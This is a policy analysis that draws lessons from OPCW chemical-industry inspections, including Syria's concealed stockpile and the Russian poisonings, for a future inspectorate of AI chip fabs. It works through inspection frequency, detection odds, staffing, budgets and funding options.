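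Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemicals and production facilities that Syria declared. Koblentz (2026) points out in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons anyway. His forces attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and Douma with chlorine in 2018.

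The Technical Secretariat never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. Since 2014 it has raised 26 issues with the Syrian government, and by May 2026 it had resolved only 7. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

The weapons turned up only after Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 an OPCW team, working with the new government, visited undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, puts the number of munitions at more than 70 and says the team also found sarin precursors and hexamine, a stabiliser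 that had helped investigators link earlier attacks to Assad's government. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, says some of the rockets were of the type Assad's forces used at Ghouta.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the finds "a momentous discovery" (UN News, 2026). Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW had said more cautiously in March that the former government withheld information about the extent of its programme.

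OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). On 26 November, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

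The search is far from finished. Syria had declared 26 locations. The Secretariat has information about more than 100 others and had visited just over 20 of them by May. Security threats forced its staff to leave the country in March and suspend their work there for several weeks. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

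Industry inspections don't cover any of this. The munitions were military weapons at sites that Syria had never declared, and the teams looking for them worked under special mandates. The failure was in checking a government's account of its own arsenal. OPCW staff had good reason to be suspicious for 12 years, but they could not find the weapons until a cooperative government took over. Similarly, the Libyan authorities that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 declared chemical weapons that he had kept hidden.

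### Poisonings attributed to Russia

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. A woman in nearby Amesbury died that July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the same agent. The United Kingdom blames Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies involvement.

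The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed in the early 1990s that the Soviet Union had developed the Novichoks. Tucker warned in 2007 that most were still missing from the Schedules. He explained that Russia refused to admit developing them and that several Western governments feared that listing them would make their chemical structures public. He added that some Novichoks lack the carbon–phosphorus bond typical of sarin, which makes them harder to identify.

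A complete list would probably not have led inspectors to the right laboratory. A lethal dose of nerve agent is far less than a gram, while the inspection threshold for an OCPF is 200 tonnes a year. Schedule 1 has much lower limits, but a government can leave a secret laboratory out of its declaration.

The case of Alexei Navalny is similar. Epibatidine, the toxin that five European governments say killed him, is more toxic than the nerve agent VX but is not on any Schedule. Laboratories have made it since the 1990s to look for new painkillers, but according to the OPCW they abandoned the research because safe doses were too hard to control. It has very little commercial use, so inspectors have no industry to watch.

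Industry inspections also cannot detect some other violations. Chlorine contains no carbon, so a plant that makes only chlorine is not even an OCPF. OPCW analysts have found the tear gas CS in samples from battlefields in Ukraine. Police may legally use CS, and it becomes a banned weapon only when soldiers use it in combat, which nobody could detect by visiting the factory.

These cases are weak evidence of how well industry inspections work. They became known because there were victims or because a government fell. If a declared plant had made precursors for a stockpile that nobody ever used, there might have been no reason to investigate.

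### How the OPCW spends its visits

The most common criticism is that inspectors spend too much time at harmless sites. Tucker cites an estimate that 10 to 15 percent of OCPFs have equipment flexible enough to make chemical warfare agents or their precursors. On the 2015 figures, that would be about 430 to 640 sites. If all 169 inspections had gone to those sites, inspectors could have visited each one every two and a half to four years. The rules on random selection and the limits on visits to any one country would have prevented this.

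The Scientific Advisory Board's working group agreed that OCPFs vary greatly in relevance. Pesticide plants are often easy to convert, while urea and methanol plants are not. The group recommended that governments consider exempting makers of methanol, urea, formaldehyde, soap and some other products, modeled on the existing exclusion for hydrocarbons and explosives.

Politics is one reason the OPCW has not concentrated on the most flexible plants. Tucker reports that some developing countries opposed more OCPF inspections because they would have to host more of them. In 2003 Pakistan argued that inspections of plants making relatively harmless chemicals should not displace inspections of plants handling scheduled chemicals.

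Tucker also thought the OPCW was using too many inspectors to watch the destruction of old stockpiles. He wanted it to rely more on cameras and flow meters so that inspectors could visit more OCPFs. The stockpiles are now gone, but inspectors spend less time at chemical plants than they did then. The table compares his figures with the OPCW's annual report for 2024. The 2005 figure for chemical weapons covers only the monitoring of destruction.

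| Inspector-days | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 15,519 | 1,307 |
| Plants with scheduled chemicals | 1,379 | 1,082 |
| OCPFs | 1,272 | 1,141 |

### What declarations and thresholds leave out

Inspectors can check whether a government has declared its sites correctly, but the treaty has no procedure for checking that it has declared all of them. This problem worried the working group most, and more visits would not fix it. The group doubted that the existing number of inspections did much to show that a country was complying overall. It suggested that the OPCW look for undeclared sites using trade data, company websites, satellite images and other public sources. It also proposed auditing National Authorities, and thought that countries with reliable systems could receive fewer plant inspections in return. The Director-General of the OPCW agreed with the report.

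Some dangerous plants also produce too little to require declaration. For example, the group said that makers of highly potent drugs, such as the opioid etorphine, may produce well under the OCPF thresholds.

New production methods could make concealment easier. Tucker describes microreactors, small devices that a company could run by the hundred to make large amounts of a chemical in little space and with fewer telltale emissions. Multipurpose batch plants can switch products quickly, so a government could keep the ability to make weapons at short notice without storing any, and an inspector who visited before the switch would find a lawful plant.

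Chemists also now make more products with microbes and enzymes. The working group found that governments disagreed over whether they had to declare plants that use these methods. As a result, inspectors might visit a plant in one country while an equivalent plant in another went undeclared.

In *The Future of Chemical Weapons*, Tucker (2010) returned to these concerns and added another, the spread of the chemical industry to more countries. He had warned in an earlier article that narrow routine inspections could create false confidence. This criticism is serious because a government that trusted a clean report might pay less attention to other evidence.

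### The case for the inspections

Defenders can reply that the system was never meant to catch every cheat. Even Tucker wrote that the regime had worked fairly well overall. He thought a violator was unlikely to use a Schedule 2 plant because those plants receive relatively close scrutiny. A government that avoids its declared plants has to build or convert a secret one, which costs more and gives foreign intelligence agencies something to look for.

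Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. If ten years of cheating carried a 4 percent chance of being caught, a purely calculating government would hold back only if it stood to lose at least 25 times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain. Few leaders reason so precisely, and fear of sanctions or military strikes might make even a small risk unacceptable. But governments have to believe the penalties will be imposed. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, wrote that violations had continued for nearly a decade without adequate accountability.

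Inspections also give governments a reason to keep track of their own chemical industries. British law requires companies, universities and individuals working with certain toxic chemicals to report their activities, and requires a licence to make, hold or use the most toxic ones, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. These controls apply whether or not an inspector comes. An inspection tests them indirectly, because a string of errors at one plant may mean that the National Authority is collecting data badly everywhere.

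National controls have been uneven, however. Tucker cites a UN committee that in 2006 could find only 69 countries with any laws against chemical weapons activities. Without such laws, a government may not know what the country's companies are making.

The defenders' strongest evidence is industry's cooperation. Companies worried about their secrets before the treaty, yet the OPCW carried out all 200 industry inspections that governments had asked for in 2024. The working group found that OCPF inspections did not significantly hamper chemical companies. The OPCW now has decades of experience getting foreign inspectors into private factories, which would be valuable even if the inspectors had deterred nobody.

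### What a clean record can show

Several thousand inspections without a discovery may sound reassuring, but the arithmetic gives reason for caution. Suppose there are two possibilities, equally likely at the start: either no OCPF is cheating, or five of the 4,278 sites are, and they continue for ten years. With no cheats, a clean decade is certain. With five, it can still be quite likely:

| Chance that a visit exposes the cheating | Chance of a clean decade despite five cheats | Probability of five cheats after a clean decade |
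|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 12% |
| 50% | 37% | 27% |
| 10% | 82% | 45% |
| 5% | 91% | 48% |

If inspectors always recognised cheating, ten clean years would reduce the probability of five cheats from 50 percent to 12 percent. If they recognised it one time in ten, the probability would fall only to 45 percent. The strength of a clean record as evidence therefore depends on how often inspectors recognise cheating, and nobody knows how often OPCW inspectors would miss a well-hidden violation.

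Even perfect inspectors could not prove that they had deterred anyone, because the record would look the same if no government had ever wanted to use its commercial plants for weapons. *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes that most states follow rules because they value legitimacy, want others to show restraint or fear the consequences of enforcement. Inspections contribute directly to that fear, but they may have little to do with a government's desire for legitimacy.

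Better evidence would have to come from other sources, such as blind tests and archives. The OPCW could run tests in which a volunteer company hides a harmless substitute for a banned product and the inspectors don't know which visit is the test. Syria's new government has also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Flatoff. If Assad's officials ever considered using declared commercial plants, those papers might show why they decided for or against it.

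### Which failures would recur at fabs

Undeclared sites would remain a weakness of any fab agreement, because inspectors working from a list of declared fabs would have no reason to go anywhere else. Secret fabs would be much rarer than secret chemical laboratories, because fabs are expensive and depend on a few machine suppliers. But the inspectorate would still need satellite images, machine sales records and intelligence from governments to look for them.

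A hidden stockpile may be the more likely problem. Syria kept weapons it had from before it joined the Convention, and a government could likewise keep AI chips that its fabs had made before an agreement began. Fab inspectors would arrive too late to count those chips, so the agreement would need a separate declaration of existing chips, checked by inspections of data centres and warehouses.

Fab inspectors would also face concealment by the state. Some of the OPCW's information about undeclared cylinders in Syria came from weapons experts who had worked for the country's former National Authority. A fab inspectorate would depend on similar government offices for escorts and much of its data. If a government ordered a foundry to cheat, the company, the escorts and the customs service could all give inspectors the same false account.

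Delay would do more damage with AI chips than it did with chemical weapons in Syria. An aerial bomb from 2013 can still be dangerous in 2026, so finding it late is worthwhile, but AI chips are most useful in their first few years. If inspectors spent 12 years arguing with a government about missing chips, the government would have finished using them long before the dispute ended.

Fab inspections would not suffer from low coverage, because there are few enough advanced fabs for inspectors to visit them all. Small quantities would also matter less. A few milligrams of nerve agent can kill someone, which makes poisonings hard to prevent, but a few dozen AI chips add little to a country's computing power. There is also no equivalent yet of the microreactor that would let a company make advanced chips in a small, ordinary building.

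A clean record would therefore mean more at fabs than at chemical plants. Every fab would be visited, so the main uncertainty would be whether inspectors in the building recognised an undeclared run. The inspectorate could measure this with blind tests, in which a company leaves a few marked lots out of its records and tells the inspectorate's headquarters but not the visiting team. If teams missed half of these lots, governments would know not to trust clean reports much. Even a high detection rate in these tests would be an upper limit, because a government that was really cheating would work harder to hide its wafers than a company taking part in a test.

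## Planning and paying for a year of chip-fab inspections

The number of factories inspectors can visit in a year depends on money as well as selection rules. At the OPCW, the Director-General drafts a two-year budget, the Executive Council reviews it, and the yearly conference of States Parties adopts it. The same decision sets the number of Article VI inspections, so governments negotiate the budget and the number of inspections together.

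### Getting back to 241 inspections

Before the pandemic the OPCW carried out 241 Article VI inspections a year. In both 2018 and 2019, 169 of them were at OCPFs, according to the OPCW. When the pandemic disrupted travel, OCPF inspections fell to 55 in 2020, a third of the number budgeted, and to 38 in 2021, less than a quarter of the number planned. By 2024 the total for all types of site had recovered to 200. In its November 2025 budget decision, the conference approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW 2025).

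India objected to the lower figure for 2026. India's *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the Executive Council, argued that the OPCW could carry out 241 inspections without a larger budget. At the conference the following month, India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* said that 241 would restore the old level rather than increase it, and suggested using money left over from 2024 if funds ran short. India already receives close to the maximum number of Schedule 3 and OCPF visits that the treaty allows one country, so most of the extra inspections would probably take place in other countries.

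The United Kingdom took the same side, welcoming the return to 241 in its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. The British ambassador repeated this support in March 2026 (Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

The figure for 2027 was provisional, because the conference planned to reassess the OPCW's finances during 2026. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on a draft budget for 2027, but it is unclear whether the revised budget kept the 241 inspections. Even if it did, the OPCW may not have the money to carry them out.

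### What an inspection costs

The OPCW's budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification. Dividing the verification money by 210 inspections gives an upper bound of about €158,000 per inspection, because the same money also pays for work on chemical weapons, the staff who process declarations, and the laboratory.

An extra inspection probably costs much less. The 2027 verification budget covers 31 more inspections than the 2026 budget but is only about €963,000 higher, which is roughly €31,000 per additional inspection. The figure is rough because other verification costs may have changed too, but it fits India's argument that 241 inspections were affordable. Once an inspectorate has hired its staff and equipped its laboratory, another visit mostly adds travel and working time.

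A new inspectorate would start without those things, and it would also need managers, translators, secure computers and a building. If the OPCW's whole budget went to its 210 industry inspections, each would cost about €395,000.

### What happens when a large payer is late

Governments have tried to keep the OPCW's budget to "zero nominal growth", which means the same number of euros each year regardless of inflation. The OPCW's *Draft Revised Programme and Budget for 2025* (2024) assumed that staff costs would rise by 2.2 percent that year. If they kept rising at that rate, a frozen budget would pay for about 10 percent less work after five years.

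Late payments also reduce the number of inspections, because money that arrives after the year ends cannot pay for inspections the OPCW has already cancelled. Late dues and other leftover money from 2023 came to €3.4 million, and the conference put about half of that into cybersecurity and building security. In November 2025, 32 States Parties were behind on their dues.

A year later, on 23 November 2026, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told member states that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The Russian state news agency Sputnik put the gap at about €20 million (*禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作*, 2026). Dallafior said she had told every branch of the Secretariat to pause operational work from 1 December and review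 its plans for 2027. Koblentz had reported in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

The OPCW keeps a reserve for cash shortages, but its target of €8 million to €9 million is less than half of the missing amount and would cover five or six weeks of normal spending.

A three-month pause in inspections would make little difference at an OCPF that is inspected about once every 30 years. But a fab could make 1,700 undeclared wafers from start to finish in that time. A fab inspectorate would therefore need steadier funding than the OPCW has, even if its total budget were smaller.

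### Finding and keeping inspectors

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 Uppsala University analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The Office of Technology Assessment expected far more in 1993, between 250 and 400. OPCW inspectors spent about 3,530 inspector-days in the field in 2024, or roughly 35 days each. Travel, training, reports and leave presumably take up much of the rest of their year, and the OPCW also needs people ready for special missions such as those in Syria.

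OPCW staff can normally stay for no more than seven years. Turnover gives more nationalities a chance to serve and makes it harder for anyone to build a career on pleasing one government. But even if every inspector stayed the full seven years, the OPCW would have to replace about 14 of the 100 each year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the limit for a loss of expertise.

The limit would be especially awkward for a fab inspectorate, because protecting trade secrets may require barring inspectors from working for chip companies for several years after they leave. An engineer who joined at 35 would have to leave at 42 and stay out of the industry until perhaps 45, when much of what they knew would be out of date. Few good engineers would accept those terms without high pay or a much longer contract. The simplest solution would be to let inspectors stay until retirement and move them between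 fabs every year or two to keep them from growing too close to one company.

Pay would be another difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of OPCW and nuclear inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior machine-learning engineers at the leading AI companies. The gap would be smaller for fab inspectors because most would be manufacturing engineers or people who can search production records. Foundries could still outbid the inspectorate for the best candidates.

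### What the published proposals borrow

Several proposals from researchers for verifying AI agreements involve inspecting fabs or tracking the chips they make. These proposals draw at least as much on nuclear arms control as on the Convention.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws only on the nuclear record. Training advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors would have a scarce input to account for, as they do with enriched uranium. Baker concludes that the challenges would be manageable with enough preparation. He recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with powers that governments could quickly extend if they later wanted a stricter agreement.

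*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists fab inspections among ten methods. It groups them with inspections of data centres and AI developers as methods that require the host country's consent. Routine inspections under the Convention also depend on the host country's cooperation. Other methods on the list, such as satellite imagery and energy monitoring, need little or no access and have long been part of nuclear arms control.

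The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has made two proposals. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that aren't ready. This supports starting with human inspectors at fabs instead of waiting for tamper-proof tracking devices inside chips.

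The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes much further. It would have an international body monitor chip production and track every new AI chip until it reached a declared data centre, much as nuclear inspectors track fissile material. The draft also includes challenge inspections, the Convention's best-known power, which no government has ever used.

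The Uppsala analysis, which covers AI treaties in general rather than fabs, recommends an organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it works with industry. Its main tool would be a monitoring network inspired by the body that watches for nuclear tests, which has 337 monitoring facilities worldwide. On-site inspections would be a second layer, and unusual readings would automatically trigger challenge inspections.

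| Proposal | Closest to the Convention | Closest to nuclear practice |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Little | Accounting for a scarce input |
| Wasil, Reed and colleagues | Visits with the host's consent | Satellites and other remote methods |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors inside private sites | Human access where technical tools fall short |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Challenge inspections | Following each item from production to use |
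| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A permanent international inspectorate | Continuous remote monitoring |

The monitoring network in the Uppsala proposal would use data on electricity, semiconductor exports and cloud computing. It might reveal a secret data centre, but it would probably miss an undeclared run, because 1,700 extra wafers would hardly change a fab's electricity use. Continuous monitoring would have to happen inside the fab, for instance through machine logs and cameras at the exits.

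The analysis makes a better case for an international inspectorate. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the two sides inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while treaties with more members used an organisation's inspectors 47 percent of the time. One reason is that mutual inspections become unmanageable as membership grows. With 190 countries, there are nearly 36,000 possible pairings of an inspecting country and an inspected one.

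That reason is weaker for fabs, because five hosts have only 20 such pairings. The United States and China could send inspectors to each other's fabs without creating a new organisation. But according to the same analysis, other countries find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political, which matters a great deal when the hosts are commercial rivals. Taiwan's uncertain legal status is a further complication, because China would be unlikely to sign an agreement that treated Taiwan's government as an equal party.

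The IAEA bases how often it inspects nuclear material on how quickly a country could turn that material into a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month and of spent reactor fuel within about three months. The same reasoning at a fab would start from the roughly three months a wafer spends in production. The Convention's limits on visits are not tied to how long cheating takes.

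### A year at 30 fabs

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the question of how to staff an AI inspectorate to later work. The illustrative plan below assumes 30 fabs, which is more than the dozen or so sites that make advanced chips today, to allow for sites with several fabs and for new construction.

It compares two schedules of visits with a permanent presence. On each visit, five inspectors stay for four days. Under the permanent presence, two resident inspectors are on duty in every eight-hour shift, all year.

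| | Four visits a year | Twelve visits a year | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 30 × 4 × 5 × 4 | 30 × 12 × 5 × 4 | 30 × 2 × 3 × 365 |
| Work on site | 2,400 inspector-days | 7,200 inspector-days | 65,700 shifts |
| Inspectors on the payroll | About 70 | About 200 | About 300 |
| Yearly cost of verification | €23 million | €68 million | €100 million |
| Chance that inspectors are present during a 90-day run | 63% | 95% | 100% |

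The staffing figures assume that visiting inspectors spend 35 days a year on site, as OPCW inspectors do, and that resident inspectors work 220 shifts a year. The cost figures assume €332,000 per inspector, which is the OPCW's 2026 verification budget divided by its roughly 100 inspectors. They exclude most headquarters costs and any extra pay to attract engineers.

Four visits a year to 30 fabs would take slightly more inspector time on site than all of the OPCW's industry inspections in 2024, which took 2,223 inspector-days. Because the fab inspections would cover far fewer sites, inspectors would spend much more time at each one.

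The number of visiting inspectors is the least certain part of the plan. A fab inspectorate would have no other missions to prepare for, so its staff could probably spend more time on site. If each inspector spent 60 days a year on site, four visits a year would need 40 inspectors and twelve would need 120. Resident inspectors would then look much more expensive by comparison.

### Timing the visits

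The 63 and 95 percent figures assume that visits come at completely random times. The schedule has an average rate, but a fab might get three visits in one year and six in the next. For a run that lasts 90 days, the chance that at least one visit begins during it is:

1 − e^(−n × 90/365)

Here n is the average number of visits a year, and e is about 2.718. With four visits a year, the expected number during the run is 0.99, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent. With twelve, these rise to 2.96 and 95 percent. If the inspectorate made exactly four or twelve visits each year on independently chosen dates, the chances would be slightly higher, at 68 and 97 percent.

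Completely random visits sometimes come close together and leave long gaps. Spreading them out would help, but it would also let a company predict some of the gaps. If inspectors came once in each quarter, on a random day, they would be present during about 83 percent of runs that began on a random date. But a company visited on January 2 would know that nobody was coming until April. It could start a run the next day and finish nearly all the wafers before inspectors could return.

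More frequent visits close this gap. If inspectors visit on one random day in each month, consecutive visits are never much more than two months apart, so a 90-day run would always overlap with at least one visit, even if the company started it as soon as a team left. Twelve visits on completely random days would miss about one run in 20.

One visit at a random time in every six-week period would also catch every run of 90 days. It would take about 5,200 inspector-days a year at 30 fabs and cost around €49 million on the same assumptions. Monthly visits would cost €19 million more but would protect against rushed production. Under the six-week schedule, two visits could be 12 weeks apart, and a run that took only 70 days could fit between them.

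### Recognising the run

Inspectors who are in the fab at the right time still have to notice the undeclared wafers. If each visit during a run has a fixed chance of exposing it, the chance of detection with completely random visits is:

| Chance that a visit during the run exposes it | Four visits a year | Twelve visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 95% |
| 50% | 39% | 77% |
| 20% | 18% | 45% |
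| 10% | 9% | 26% |

Inspectors who recognise a run one time in five would detect less in twelve visits than inspectors who always recognise it would in four. Money could therefore be better spent on training and access to records than on more flights.

Longer visits would also make detection more likely. In four days, two members of a team could check about 400 pods, compared with 100 in a single long day. If a company spread its run over the year and had only 17 undeclared pods in the fab at a time, checking 400 pods instead of 100 would raise the chance of picking at least one of them from about 50 percent to 95 percent. The other three inspectors could work on the machine logs, the masks and the shipping records.

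These odds apply only if the pods are in the building and their records do not match the wafers inside, so a larger team cannot replace short notice and independent machine logs.

### Visitors or residents

Resident inspectors have a well-known precedent. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years. They watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

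The illustrative plan has about ten resident inspectors per fab, a third of the number at Votkinsk. Their job would be harder. An SS-20 was more than 16 metres long, so inspectors could concentrate on vehicles large enough to carry one. At a fab, guards would have to check every car and bag.

Two people also could not watch about 2,500 moving pods. The main advantage of resident inspectors is that they can inspect without notice. They could open a pod at three in the morning, or go straight to a machine with unexplained work in its log. A company would have to keep up its deception around the clock for three months, rather than for a few days after learning that a team was coming.

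They would also keep working if travel stopped. In 2020 the OPCW carried out a third of its planned OCPF inspections. If a schedule of four random visits a year were cut to a third, the chance of an inspector visiting during a 90-day run would fall from 63 percent to about 27 percent. At the 2021 rate, it would be 21 percent.

Stationing inspectors permanently at a fab has drawbacks. Resident inspectors would learn far more about a company's orders and methods than visiting inspectors would, and they might come to trust the people they worked beside every day. A host government could make their lives unpleasant by delaying visas or restricting where they lived. Foundries would have good reason to prefer a team that visited once a month.

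Nuclear inspectors often use cameras and seals to monitor sites between visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties that rely on an organisation's own inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as treaties in which countries inspect each other. At a fab, sealed cameras could watch the places where pods enter and leave the production area, and the machines could send digital fingerprints of their logs to the inspectorate. The company would have to accept equipment it did not control, but it would have fewer outsiders on site.

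A sensible compromise would be monthly visits and sealed cameras at most fabs, with resident inspectors only at the largest, where a production run would be easiest to hide and the disruption easiest to bear. If six of the 30 fabs had resident inspectors and the others had monthly visits, the inspectorate would need about 220 inspectors and €74 million a year, plus the cost of the cameras.

### Who might pay

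Under the Convention, members share most of the OPCW's costs according to the United Nations scale, which is based mainly on national income. The United States pays about 22 percent and China about 20 percent. Even members with hardly any chemical industry contribute, because all members are supposed to benefit.

This scale would be a poor way to fund fab inspections. Two rivals would provide more than 40 percent of the money, and either could cripple the inspectorate by not paying. The scale also sets no share for Taiwan, the most important host of inspections, because Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations.

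Voluntary contributions are useful for urgent work. By March 2026 the United Kingdom had given more than £3 million to the OPCW's missions in Syria since the fall of Assad, according to Rampling. But donors can stop at any time, and an inspectorate can't offer engineers long contracts if it relies on one-off gifts.

Another option is to charge whoever makes the inspections necessary, as the Convention does for chemical weapons. Countries that possess chemical weapons must reimburse the OPCW for checking the storage and destruction of those weapons. The OPCW expected about €248,000 from these reimbursements in 2026. It does not charge chemical companies for Article VI inspections.

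Foundries could afford a fee much more easily than most chemical companies could. If each of the 30 fabs started 20,000 wafers a month, they would start 7.2 million a year, and even the €100 million plan would cost about €14 per wafer. By industry estimates, a finished wafer from an advanced fab sells for more than $10,000. The foundries would probably pass the cost on to companies that buy AI chips, but it would add very little to what those companies pay.

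A flat yearly fee for each fab would be better than a fee on each wafer, which would slightly reward a company for declaring fewer wafers. The flat fee would be about €2.3 million for monthly visits and €3.3 million for resident inspectors. Governments could make payment a condition of the fab's operating licence and collect the fee a year in advance, so that a company could not withhold money after an unwelcome finding.

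The company's payments would still pass through the host government, which could withhold them during a dispute. The inspectorate should therefore hold a reserve larger than any one country's yearly payments. If the United States hosted eight of the 30 fabs, its share would be about 27 percent of the €68 million plan, or €18 million. If those payments stopped, a reserve of about a tenth of the yearly budget, the same proportion as the OPCW's, would run out in less than five months.
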